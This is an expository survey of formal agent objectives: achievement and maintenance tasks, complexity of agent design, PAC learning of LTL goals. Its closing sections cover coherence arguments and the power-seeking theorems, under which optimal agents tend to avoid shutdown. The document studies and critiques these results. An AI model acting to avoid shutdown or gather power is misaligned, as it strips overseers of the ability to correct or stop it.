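Whether an agent can win also depends on the plans it has. Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, use the same growing and shrinking sets to check agents that choose from a library of ready-made plans. They count an action as available only if one of those plans recommends it for a current goal. In their example, two players race to bring a piece of gold to a depot. A player with plans for moving, picking up gold and dropping it can always win from its starting position. Without the plans for picking up gold, it may lose, even though it is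 physically able to pick up the gold.

### Boolean combinations and the accept state

*Optimistic and Disjunctive Agent Design Problems*, by Wooldridge and Dunne, studies two ways to combine achievement and maintenance tasks. A combined task asks the agent to reach a goal while maintaining some condition, as in a clean delivery. A disjunctive task lists several goals, each with its own condition to maintain, and every run must satisfy at least one of these pairs.

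Different runs can satisfy different pairs. Suppose the shopper from the earlier example needs two of the same item, so the task is "get bread and never milk, or get milk and never bread". Chance decides which item the first shop has, so the shopper can't guarantee either pair. But it can guarantee the disjunction by buying the same item again at the second shop. To do this, it must remember what it bought first, whereas reaching and avoiding on their own did not require memory.

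Dunne and colleagues also allow any Boolean combination of visits to states, built with "and", "or" and "not". The original shopping task is one such combination: visit e₁ or e₄, and visit e₂ or e₅. With the courier's four states, a designer can choose G in 16 ways and B in 16 ways, but Boolean combinations give 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities, because each of the 16 possible sets of visited states can be made a pass or a fail separately.

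Achievement tasks can express even more if the designer may change the environment. Suppose that every run is finite and that a procedure can check whether a finished run satisfies a predicate Ψ. The designer adds a new state, "accept", which the environment enters at the end of a run exactly when the run satisfies Ψ. Any task specified by such a predicate then becomes an achievement task with G = {accept}. Wooldridge's model allows this because the state transformer can depend on the whole run. For the courier, a final check would lead to "accept" after a clean delivery and to "reject" after anything else. A maintenance task with B = {reject} would also work.

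This reduction is useful in proofs because a result about achievement tasks in history-dependent environments applies to every condition a procedure can check on finite runs. It helps designers less, since they still have to write Ψ, now as part of the environment's description. To use the growing-set procedure, they also have to enlarge the states to record everything the check depends on.

### What the set of visited states leaves out

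Without such changes, a Boolean combination depends only on which states a run visited, not on when or how often. It therefore can't express the earlier conditions about seeing the client before the office and answering every request. It also can't require a guard to pass the gate at least three times.

How much this matters depends on what the states record. *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) gives the example of an assistant that must not book travel until the budget is approved. If each state records only the latest event, a run that books before approval visits the same two states as a run that books after it, so no Boolean combination of achievement and maintenance tasks can distinguish them. If each state records both whether the trip is booked and whether the budget is approved, the designer can use a maintenance task in which B contains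 every state with a booked trip and no approval.

Sometimes a designer wants to leave the order of an agent's goals open. Yao and colleagues describe a Mars rover that must do a soil experiment at one place and recharge at another, with only enough power to reach one of them. The rover has to recharge first, but the designer doesn't have to foresee this, because the task "eventually do the experiment and eventually recharge" lets the rover work out the order.

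### Safety and liveness

Researchers who verify programs divide conditions on endless runs in a similar way. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. More precisely, a condition is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a run that satisfies it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into a run that satisfies it. Both definitions cover all conceivable continuations, including those that a particular environment rules out.

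Every maintenance task is a safety property, because nothing can undo a visit to B. Every achievement task is a liveness property if G contains at least one state, because a run could always reach G later. But safety and liveness properties also include many other conditions. For example, "don't report before delivering" is a safety property, and "return to the dock again and again" is a liveness property. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "Deliver eventually" is a liveness property, but "deliver within ten moves" is a safety property, because a run with no delivery in its first ten moves can't meet the condition later.

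People usually prove safety and liveness properties in different ways, and each of the two procedures for the courier produces one kind of proof. To prove a safety property, they find a set of acceptable states that the agent never leaves, such as the set that remains when the shrinking procedure stops. To prove a liveness property, they find a quantity that keeps falling until the good event happens. In the growing procedure, this quantity is the number of the round in which the procedure added the current state. The corridor has no such quantity because the slow move may make no progress.

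Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every condition on endless runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "nothing spills until the load arrives" combines the safety property "nothing spills before the load arrives" with the liveness property "the load eventually arrives".

Their construction works for any condition P. The safety part accepts a run if each of its finite beginnings could still lead to a run that satisfies P. The liveness part accepts every run that satisfies P and every run with a finite beginning that rules P out. It is a liveness property because any finite beginning either has a continuation that satisfies P or already rules P out. The safety part rejects the runs that the liveness part added, so the runs that pass both parts are exactly those that satisfy P.

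The theorem does not show that every task combines one achievement task with one maintenance task. "Return to the dock again and again" is a liveness property, so its safety part accepts every run. But it is not an achievement task for any choice of G, because one visit to a goal state is always enough for an achievement task.

### Goals inside an agent's program

A run predicate is a standard for judging an agent from outside. In many agent programming languages, the agent also stores goals and uses them to choose plans. In *Goals in Agent Systems*, van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) define a goal as a mental attitude that represents preferred courses of events which the agent has chosen to put effort into bringing about. They contrast goals with the specifications used in software verification, which no part of the program has to pursue.

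Besides achievement and maintenance goals, their survey includes perform goals and query goals. A perform goal is to carry out an action. Since G contains only states, an achievement task can express this only if the state records the latest action. A query goal is to find something out, such as whether a door is locked. The agent meets this goal once it believes either that the door is locked or that it isn't. This condition is about the agent's memory, but the states in E describe only the environment.

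An agent that stores a goal also needs rules for when to stop pursuing it. The agent may suspend the goal while it works on something more urgent, and it eventually drops the goal. In the framework that Dastani and colleagues use, the agent drops an achievement goal exactly when it knows that the goal is true or has become impossible. The condition "eventually G" contains no instruction to stop, although nothing after the first visit to G changes whether the run passes.

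The designer has to decide when a goal counts as impossible. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2023), in *Maintenance commitments*, give each goal a success condition and a failure condition. In their example, a gardener's goal of checking a lawn fails if the gardener's car breaks down, so the gardener gives up even if a neighbour could have offered a lift.

Dropping a goal as soon as it is achieved can also be a mistake. An assistant that books a meeting has achieved its goal once the meeting is in everyone's calendar, but if a key participant can no longer attend, the assistant should negotiate a new time. Dastani and colleagues propose a goal that combines achieving with maintaining: "eventually the meeting is scheduled, and from then on the participants are available until it takes place".

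### Preventing damage and repairing it

In ordinary use, "maintain" often allows for repairs. A gardener who agrees to keep a lawn green hasn't broken the agreement when a brown patch appears, provided the gardener treats it. Telang and colleagues point out that "always green" rules out even a temporary brown patch. They make the same argument about a homeowner who misses a mortgage payment and pays it later with a penalty, and about a manufacturer that services an aircraft engine when it stops running.

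Changing the set B doesn't solve the problem. If B contains every state with a brown lawn, the gardener fails on the first brown day. If it contains only states with a dead lawn, the gardener can leave the grass brown all summer without failing.

Researchers distinguish proactive maintenance, in which the agent foresees a violation and prevents it, from reactive maintenance, in which the agent repairs a violation after it occurs. Telang and colleagues describe reactive maintenance as a cycle, using the example of keeping a lawn green. While the lawn is green, the agent only monitors it. When the lawn turns brown, the agent may adopt an achievement goal to restore it, such as hiring a gardener, and it returns to monitoring once the grass is green again. The cycle ends if the owner drops the goal or moves out, or if the lawn dies.

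Van Riemsdijk and colleagues write reactive maintenance as "always, if the condition is false, then eventually it is true". This is equivalent to "always eventually true", because a condition that is already true also counts as "eventually true". Reactive maintenance is therefore a liveness property, while proactive maintenance is a safety property.

The reactive kind is easier to program because the agent doesn't have to predict the results of its actions. Yadav and Sardina reported in 2012 that almost all platforms for agents with beliefs, goals and plans supported only this kind. Their example is a Mars robot that refuels whenever its fuel falls below a threshold, which works only if the threshold leaves enough fuel to reach the pump. Waiting for a violation is unacceptable when the violation would cause damage that nobody can repair.

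### Recovery within k undisturbed steps

Even "always eventually true" can be too strict for an agent that other people keep interrupting. In *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, Baral, Eiter and colleagues consider a customer service agent that must keep its inbox empty. If requests arrive fast enough, the inbox never empties however hard the agent works, so the agent fails the condition just as one that never answers anything would.

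They work through a similar case with two buffers that each hold up to three items. New items arrive in the first buffer. The agent can move an item to the second buffer, then process and remove it there. The goal is to keep the first buffer empty. Suppose the first buffer holds one item and the second holds two. An item arrives, and the agent moves one to the second buffer. That buffer is now full, so the agent has to process an item to make room. The buffers then hold one and two items again, so one arrival every three steps can keep the first buffer from ever emptying.

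Baral and colleagues instead say that an agent k-maintains a condition if, from every state that can arise, its own actions make the condition true within k steps, as long as nothing interferes during those steps. These states include the ones that follow an interruption, so after each interruption the agent must again be able to make the condition true within k undisturbed steps.

In the buffer example, the worst case is when both buffers are full. The agent processes three items to make room and moves three across, which takes six steps, so it can 6-maintain an empty first buffer. Emptying the second buffer as well takes three more steps, so it can 9-maintain two empty buffers. If an interruption could lead to a state from which the agent cannot recover, no value of k would be large enough.

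To check this standard, an observer must know which changes the agent caused, and an ordinary sequence of environment states doesn't include that information. Baral and colleagues suggest adding a fact to the state that records whether something interfered. The requirement then becomes "at every instant, within k steps, either the condition is true or something interferes". This is a safety property, which means that a finite record is enough to prove a violation. If k steps pass without interference and the condition never becomes true, the agent has failed. No finite record could prove a violation of "always eventually true".

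However, an agent can meet this standard without ever emptying its inbox, because the requirement applies only if the interruptions stop. Judging the agent by how it responds is fair but may not satisfy its customers. A designer who needs the result has to limit the interruptions or require less. In the buffer example, the agent can always bring the first buffer back to at most two items, because nothing more can arrive while it is full.

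### Do the two kinds differ only in duration?

*Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016) argues that achievement and maintenance are one kind of goal, because a goal state in the physical world must last for some time, if only long enough for someone to detect it. On this account, an achievement goal needs to hold only briefly compared with the length of the task, while a maintenance goal needs to hold for longer.

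Classifying tasks by duration works well at the extremes. On a run of ten instants, a condition that must hold for at least one instant is an achievement task, and one that must hold for all ten is a maintenance task. But duration alone doesn't settle the cases in between. "Green for five instants in a row" lets the gardener choose when to start and try again after a failure, while "green for the first five instants" allows neither. On an endless run, "always green" and "eventually always green" both require the lawn to stay green forever from some point on, but only the second allows it to be brown for the first month.

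A single family of goals therefore needs at least two parameters, one for how long the condition must hold and one for when it must begin. Thórisson and colleagues' examples do specify times, such as holding a value between times 5 and 10. But clock times aren't always enough. In the meeting example, two events set the interval, because the participants must stay available from the booking until the meeting.

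## How hard is it to find or learn an agent that does the task?

We could settle the courier's tasks in a few rounds with the growing and shrinking sets because there were only four states, and the next state depended only on the present state and the action. Wooldridge's agent design problem is the same question without those two restrictions: given an environment and a task, is there an agent that is sure to succeed? Under this pessimistic standard, every run the agent can produce must pass.

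Researchers measure the difficulty by how fast the time or memory a computer needs grows with the size of the input. The input here consists of the states, the actions, the goal or bad states, and a program that computes the state transformer τ. A limit on the number of moves counts at face value, so a limit of 1,000 moves adds 1,000 to the size. These are the classes needed below:

| Class | What it means |
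|---|---|
| NL | a computer with room for little more than a few counters can confirm a "yes" if it guesses each step correctly |
| P | the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size |
| NP | a computer can check a proposed solution in that much time |
| co-NP | a computer can check a proposed counterexample in that much time |
| Σ₂ᵖ | "yes" means that one short choice works against every short response, and each pairing is quick to check |
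| PSPACE | the memory needed grows no faster than a power of the input size, but the time may grow exponentially |
| 2EXPTIME | the time may grow as 2 to a power that is itself exponential |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most researchers believe that NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution, but nobody has proved it.

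For achievement and maintenance tasks, the answers depend on whether runs have a limit, whether τ depends on history, and whether an action can have more than one outcome:

| Environment | Several possible outcomes | One outcome per action |
|---|---|---|
| no limit on moves, history matters | undecidable | undecidable |
| limited moves, history matters | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| limited moves, history doesn't matter | P-complete | NL-complete |

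### Runs without a limit

A problem is undecidable if no procedure gives the right answer in every case. Stewart (2003), in *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems*, attributes the undecidability here to the halting problem. For any computer program, we can build an environment with one action, "wait", and two states, "running" and "halted". After n waits, τ simulates the first n steps of the program and moves to "halted" if the program has stopped by then. The agent reaches "halted" if and only if the program stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether a program will stop.

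Achievement is at least recursively enumerable, which means that a search will eventually confirm that a successful agent exists if there is one, but may run forever if there is none. The search checks whether an agent can guarantee success within one move, then within two, and so on. This works because any agent that is sure to reach the goal always does so within some fixed number of moves. Only finitely many states can follow each action, so if the agent could go any number of moves without reaching the goal, it would also have an endless run that never reaches it.

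For maintenance tasks, no search can always confirm success, even when the agent can succeed. In the same environment, with "halted" as the bad state, the agent succeeds exactly when the program never halts. A search can confirm failure, because if failure is unavoidable, it happens within some finite number of moves. But no number of safe moves proves that the next one is safe. If a second search could always confirm success, running both in parallel would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

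Both results require that τ can depend on an ever longer history. When τ doesn't depend on history, the growing and shrinking sets can be used to find an answer even for endless runs.

### Runs with a limit

Suppose an agent has a limited number of moves to open a door with 20 switches. It sets the switches on or off one after another, and the door opens if the settings satisfy a formula built into the environment. Finding a list of settings that works may mean trying up to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them, and every extra switch doubles the number. A proposed list is easy to check by simulating the run, because each action has one outcome. Deciding whether an agent can succeed within a limited number of moves is therefore in NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents* (Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge, 2003) uses a construction of this kind to show that the problem is as hard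 as any in NP.

Now suppose the environment sets every second switch as it likes. A full plan must include a reply to each thing the environment might have done so far. If the agent has ten switches of its own, its plan needs up to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 entries, and if it has 40, about a trillion. Such a plan can't be checked quickly because even writing it down takes too long. But a computer can explore the game one run at a time, reusing its memory when it backs up to try another move. It therefore needs little memory but possibly a huge amount of time, which puts the problem in PSPACE.

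When history doesn't matter, many runs lead to the same situation, and a computer has to analyse each situation only once. The courier has about 62 billion possible runs after ten moves, but only 40 combinations of state and moves remaining. If each action also has a single outcome, the problem is like finding a route on a map.

State augmentation removes the objective's dependence on history, but it often greatly increases the number of states. Even an algorithm that is fast relative to the number of states may then have too many to process.

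### Other standards and combined tasks

Wooldridge and Dunne introduced the optimistic version of the problem, which is to decide whether some agent has any chance of reaching a goal state. Stewart reports that this is NP-complete when runs are limited in length and history matters. One successful run is enough to show that such an agent exists, so the environment's other possible choices can be ignored. If each action has only one possible outcome, the optimistic and pessimistic versions are the same.

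A probabilistic version asks whether some agent succeeds with probability at least p. If the number of moves is limited and every possible outcome has positive probability, p = 1 requires success on every possible run. This is the pessimistic question, so the general problem is at least as hard. It is also in PSPACE, because the same run-by-run search can compute the best probability by taking the highest value at the agent's turns and the probability-weighted average at the environment's. Accepting 99% instead of certainty therefore doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case, though more agents may qualify.

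Laurence and colleagues report an earlier theorem that, in bounded environments with history, every Boolean combination of visits to states is exactly as hard as plain achievement unless it passes all runs or fails all runs. The accept-state construction explains why these combinations can't be harder. They can't be easier because a set of visited states that passes can be changed one state at a time into a set that fails, and at some step adding or removing a single state s must change the result from pass to fail. An environment can lead the agent through the other states in the set, make it play a hard achievement game, and then send it through s or past s depending on whether it won. The agent then satisfies the combination only if it wins the game.

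When history doesn't matter, a combination of tasks can be harder than each task alone. For example, deciding whether an agent can visit all n places on an ordinary map within n − 1 moves is NP-complete, although finding a route to any one place is easy.

### Agents with little memory

Even when a successful agent exists, its program may be too long to store. Laurence and colleagues therefore restrict the search to reactive agents, but still let the environment depend on history. A reactive agent is a table with one action per state, so a table for 100 states and four possible actions takes only 200 bits.

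For reactive agents, the problem drops from PSPACE-complete to Σ₂ᵖ-complete when actions can have several outcomes. In the switch game, suppose each of the agent's turns has its own state, which shows only which switch comes next. A reactive agent then has one fixed setting for each of its switches and can't respond to what the environment did. Instead of the two sides alternating moves, the designer fixes all the agent's settings, and the environment then makes the moves that are worst for the agent. When each action has only one outcome, the problem remains NP-complete.

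The restriction can also make a solvable task unsolvable, as in the example of the shopper without memory. Laurence and colleagues consider a compromise, the k-reactive agent, which uses the last k states and the actions between them. For any fixed k, the problem has the same complexity as for a reactive agent, but the table grows quickly with k. With 100 states and four actions, k = 3 gives up to 100³ × 4² = 16 million entries, or about 4 megabytes.

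They also define an oblivious agent, which ignores the state and chooses each move based only on how many moves it has made. Payne's fixed list of moves across the grid was an example.

### How small can a hard problem be?

One might hope that a small environment would make the problem easy. Stewart classified both kinds of task by the numbers of states and actions, with a limit on moves and with history:

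| | One action | Two or more actions |
|---|---|---|
| One state | trivial | trivial |
| Two states | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Three or more states | co-NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Three states are enough for the full switch game. One state means that the door is open, and the other two show whether the environment's last setting was on or off. The states don't need to record anything else, because τ can depend on the history. With only one action, the agent has no choices, so the question is whether the environment can make it fail. With two states, the agent sees the same state until the door opens, so a fixed list of actions works as well as any other strategy.

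A short limit suits achievement better than maintenance. Stewart's maintenance example is a web crawler that must never gain access to data for which it lacks clearance, and a thousand moves without a violation give little assurance of that. He therefore also lets runs last up to 2ᵇ moves, where b is the limit given in the input. With b = 50, that is about 10¹⁵ moves. Each complexity class in the table is then replaced by its exponential counterpart, and even with two states and one action, the problem provably has no polynomial-time solution.

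Stewart concluded that restricting the numbers of states and actions is the wrong approach and suggested restricting τ instead. He also warned that heuristic programs that work well on large NP-complete problems would not work on PSPACE-complete ones. This seems too pessimistic about what happens in practice. His own list of PSPACE-complete problems includes planning in STRIPS, a classic language for describing actions, and planning programs solve many large STRIPS problems. If the usual beliefs about these classes are right, a completeness result shows that every fast method fails on some inputs. But the inputs in the proofs encode arbitrary computations, and tasks in a warehouse or an office seldom do.

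### Building an agent from a formula

Synthesis is the agent design problem for tasks in linear temporal logic (LTL). The input is a formula and a list of which facts the agent controls and which the environment controls. The output is an agent that satisfies the formula on every run, or a report that no such agent exists. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that synthesis from LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete. De Giacomo and Vardi later proved the same for LTLf, the version for finite runs.

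The usual method turns the formula into an automaton that reads the run and tracks whatever decides whether the formula holds, then solves a game on the automaton's states. The automaton can be very large. Suppose visitors carry badges with n-bit numbers, and the condition is "the last visitor has been here before". A formula for this needs only a few symbols per bit. But an automaton that reads the run once from the start needs a different state for each set of badges that could have appeared so far, and there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ such sets. With five bits, there are 32 badges and about 4.3 billion sets.

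Tools for LTLf nonetheless work well on many practical formulas. Because the runs are finite, the automaton is an ordinary one that standard algorithms can shrink to its smallest form, which is often small. The automaton for "The courier delivers the load" needs only two states. The game is then an achievement game whose goals are the automaton's accepting states, so the growing-set procedure solves it. LTL on endless runs requires more complicated automata, and a player in the resulting games may have to do something infinitely often.

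De Giacomo and colleagues use LTL for their business processes because the results they need about several strategic agents exist only for LTL. They note that their results also cover LTLf, because a polynomial-time translation turns every LTLf formula into an LTL formula, but that working directly in LTLf could make the constructions considerably simpler.

### Learning when the odds are unknown

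All of this assumes that the designer has a description of the environment. A reinforcement learner is usually given the states and actions but not the transition probabilities, which it has to estimate by trying actions. The standard guarantee for such learners is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The designer picks a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ. After a finite number of samples, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce an agent whose success probability is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities.

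*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL task allows this guarantee if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of initial steps always decides whether the run passes. "Deliver within ten moves" is finitary, but "eventually deliver" and "never spill" are not, so achievement and maintenance tasks in their usual form don't allow the guarantee. Neither do three textbook control problems that Yang and colleagues write in LTL, including keeping a pole upright on a moving cart ("always up") and driving an underpowered car up a mountain ("eventually at the goal").

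Their explanation uses two environments that look alike. Picture each as a gate with two levers. Each pull of one lever opens the gate with probability p, and each pull of the other jams it forever with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The levers' roles are swapped between the two environments, and the learner doesn't know which lever is which. The task is to get through the gate eventually. An agent that always pulls the opening lever succeeds with probability 1, and one that always pulls the jamming lever succeeds with probability 0.

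If p is one in a billion, a learner that makes a million practice pulls has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing anything happen. Otherwise it has to guess, and it will be completely wrong half the time. Three billion pulls would probably be enough, but not if p were one in a trillion. For any number of pulls the learner chooses in advance, some values of p are too small for it to learn the task reliably. The same problem arises if the task is "never jam the gate".

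A deadline helps. If p is one in a billion and the agent has to get through within 100 pulls, even the best agent succeeds with probability at most one in ten million, so choosing the wrong lever lowers the probability of success by at most that much. If p is large enough for the choice to matter, the learner can find the right lever in a reasonable number of pulls.

The same effect appears in ordinary reward learning. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a sample requirement proportional to SAH³/ε², up to logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions and runs of H steps. Doubling the run length multiplies this requirement by eight, and the bound is useless if run length has no limit.

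The theorem limits what we can guarantee before training. A learner may still find the best agent, and in most environments with moderate probabilities it may do so quickly.

### Changing the task or the promise

Discounting is a popular way to make an endless task behave like a finite one. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, everything after the first 100 steps is worth less than 0.0003 in total, so a learner can ignore it. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) generalises this idea to objectives where a long enough beginning of a run fixes the value to within any tolerance, and a procedure can compute how long is enough. "Eventually deliver" doesn't qualify, because a run with no delivery so far could still end up with a value of 0 or 1.

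But the bias towards early rewards can change which agent is best. Suppose one route is certain to reach the goal after 20 steps, while another reaches it after one step half the time and otherwise never. With γ = 0.9, the certain route is worth 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and the gamble is worth 0.45. Raising γ can fix this example, but for any γ below 1, the gamble still wins if the certain route is long enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 proof by Rajeev Alur and colleagues that no translation into discounted rewards preserves even near-optimality when the environment is unknown.

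Many methods match the LTL task only as γ or some other setting approaches a limit. The translations are easy to get wrong. A 2014 scheme by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues, probably the first for this kind of learning, turned out to fail on some counterexamples. Later schemes avoided these by using a different type of automaton. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* takes the same general approach, combining the environment with an automaton and allowing more flexible rewards and discounts. Under the theorem, no such scheme can guarantee a number of samples that is enough in every environment.

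Average reward avoids the bias towards early success. Palasamudram and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Le and colleagues that turns an LTL task into an average-reward problem and solves it through a series of discounted problems with γ approaching 1. The agents' success probabilities converge to the best possible value, but the method has no bound for finite samples, and Le and colleagues did not implement it.

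A designer who knows something about the environment can recover the original guarantee. If every possible transition has probability at least 0.01, then 500 pulls of one lever will reveal what it does with probability 99.3%. Other researchers assume a known mixing time (roughly, how quickly the environment forgets where it started) or a known bound on the expected number of steps to the goal in successful runs. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) applies the last of these to games with more than one player.

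Palasamudram and colleagues need no such knowledge, but they promise less. Their algorithm works in stages. In stage k, it assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, sets both the tolerance and the failure rate to 1/2ᵏ, and collects enough samples for a PAC guarantee under that assumption. Three things then happen:

1. The assumption eventually becomes true. For a lever with p at one in a billion, this happens at stage 30.
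2. The tolerance eventually becomes smaller than the gap between the best agents and the next best. There is such a gap because only finitely many deterministic reactive agents exist, and they are enough for reaching a goal. A nearly optimal agent must then be exactly optimal.
3. The failure rates add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

The algorithm therefore produces only optimal agents from some stage onwards. This is stronger than the "regret-free" guarantee that Majumdar and colleagues gave for LTL tasks in 2025, under which suboptimal agents can keep appearing forever. The stronger guarantee also extends to all LTL tasks, because known constructions reduce them to reaching a set of states.

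Within each stage, the algorithm keeps a lower and an upper estimate of the chance of reaching the goal from each state. The estimates start at 0 and 1, and the algorithm narrows the gap between them. Loops can stop the gap from closing. If two rooms lead only to each other, both can keep an upper estimate of 1 because each room's estimate is based on the other's, even though neither room leads to the goal. Palasamudram and colleagues solve this by merging the rooms into one state that keeps only the actions that lead out of the loop. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) studies environments without such loops.

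Palasamudram and colleagues found that optimal agents appeared quickly in tests on standard benchmarks. But the stage after which every agent is optimal depends on the smallest probability and on the gap between agents, which the learner doesn't know. Someone who has to stop training by a set date can't tell whether that stage has passed, and still needs either a bound on the probabilities or a deadline in the task.

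## What does the form of an objective lead a capable agent to do?

Suppose we know only that an agent maximises the expected value of some run utility. This doesn't yet let us predict anything it will do. For any agent A, we can score runs as follows:

u(r) = 1 if every action in r is the one A would take at that point, and 0 otherwise

A scores 1 on every run it can produce, so its expected utility is 1, the highest possible. An agent with any chance of acting differently scores less. For example, if A is Idle, the only run that scores 1 is the one in which the courier waits at the dock twice, so Idle is optimal and Fast and Slow both score 0.

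The construction works because runs include actions. Xu and Hubinger's *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes a world that consists of a single switch, which the agent can flip or leave alone. If one position has a higher score than the other, the best agent leaves the switch there. If both have the same score, every agent is equally good. So there is no way to score the states that makes constant flipping the only best behaviour.

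### Does coherence imply goals?

This construction is central to a dispute about advanced AI. Suppose a shopper with bread prefers bread to milk, milk to eggs and eggs to bread, and will pay a penny for each swap to something they prefer. They swap bread for eggs, eggs for milk and milk for bread, and end up with the same bread and three pence less. Coherence arguments use cases like this to show that an agent that doesn't waste resources by its own standards must act as if it maximises expected utility. Some people conclude that any sufficiently capable AI will pursue goals, and will be dangerous if those goals are even slightly wrong.

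Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepts that a very capable agent will look like an expected utility maximiser, but argues that this rules out no behaviour. His examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Each maximises the utility that the construction provides, and nobody can exploit it, because it loses nothing it cares about. Even the shopper could value the swapping itself. Appealing to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms does not help, because most of them concern gambles, and in a world without chance they would require little more than transitive preferences.

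*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Shah concedes that an agent with an explicit utility function would probably behave this way. Such a function must be fairly simple, because somebody has to write it down or a machine has to store it, and he expects simple utilities to produce goal-directed behaviour most of the time. By contrast, the construction can need a huge table. A courier that picks its moves from a table of random entries may need about five billion entries for the tenth move alone, one for each possible history.

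The utility must be over outcomes as well as simple for the prediction to hold, because "twitch at every step" is also a simple objective. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, considers Shah's argument sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directedness. Grace likewise argues that coherence arguments imply a pressure towards goals, even if they don't logically require agents to have goals.

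Training is one plausible reason why an agent might care about outcomes. If a training process grades agents by results, a shopper that swaps in circles gets a low grade, even though some utility over runs would make its behaviour optimal. People also tend to build machines to bring something about. These are good reasons to expect agents that care about outcomes, but they are facts about training and people. Shah's essay disputes only the claim that we can infer goals from intelligence alone, and he seems to be right about that.

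### How many objectives favour staying on?

If an agent cares about outcomes, we may be able to predict some of its behaviour without knowing which outcomes it prefers. Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different goals give an agent reasons to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises part of this idea as theorems about Markov decision processes.

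The argument works by counting objectives. Suppose a robot can either press its off switch or enter a hall that leads to rooms A and B. It can stay off, or stay in either room, forever. If the objective is long-run average reward, only the place where the robot ends up matters. There are six ways to assign the scores 1, 2 and 3 to the three places. Off gets the highest score in two of them, so entering the hall is better in the other four.

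The same argument works for larger environments. Suppose the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, with the states relabelled. If a reward function favours the smaller set, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives a reward function that favours the larger set. So for every reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense when they write that "most" reward functions favour an action.

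They also define power, as an agent's average ability to achieve its goals from a given state s:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for the present state, and V\*(s, γ) is the highest expected discounted total reward the agent can get from there. The average is over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front keeps the result on the scale of a single reward. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2. The hall has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two such numbers. With ten rooms instead of two, the hall's power would be 10/11.

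Models often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can't leave. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents with the highest average reward tend to avoid shutdown in many such environments. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, even though most of those functions don't resemble the game's score.

The theorems rest on several conditions:

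- The agent must be optimal, and the environment must be a finite Markov decision process that the agent can fully observe.
- The larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one. For results that hold at every discount factor, the match has to be close, including how long each option takes to reach.
- The results for average reward need less symmetry, but mostly concern where the agent ends up. A robot may still pass through a spot where it would not stay.

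An agent that looks only one step ahead may have no tendency to seek power. If every state's reward comes independently from the same distribution, two actions that each lead to one new state are equally likely to be best. Turner and colleagues also give an example in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

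A more basic criticism is that designers choose rewards rather than shuffling them at random, usually by scoring a few features, such as loads delivered or fuel used. If every feature loses the agent points and being off loses it none, the agent does best by switching itself off, however we shuffle the penalties among the features. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, but add that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to find.

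Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* considers the theorems alongside Joseph Carlsmith's argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's premises include that people will have strong incentives to build powerful, agentic systems and that aligned systems will be much harder to build. Counting reward functions cannot establish either premise. Alex Turner himself later warned against treating a reward function as the goal of the agent trained on it, because rewards shape what an agent learns but need not become what it pursues.

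### States, observations and actions

Turner also extended the counting argument to utilities over whole histories, and found that the result depends heavily on what the utility scores. Suppose our robot first decides whether to switch itself off, then picks one of four rooms at each of three steps. If it is on, it moves to the room it picks and sees it, but if it is off, it sees only darkness whichever room it picks. The table assumes that every possibility has a different score.

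| What the utility scores | Possibilities if off | Possibilities if on | Shuffled versions that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| final state | 1 | 4 | 4 in 5 |
| sequence of observations | 1 | 4³ = 64 | 64 in 65 |
| sequence of actions and observations | 64 | 64 | 1 in 2 |

Scoring sequences of observations greatly strengthens the tendency to stay on, because the robot can see 64 different sequences if it stays on but only one if it is off. Scoring actions as well removes the tendency, because the robot can still pick any of the same 64 sequences of rooms when it is off, and any of them can receive the highest utility.

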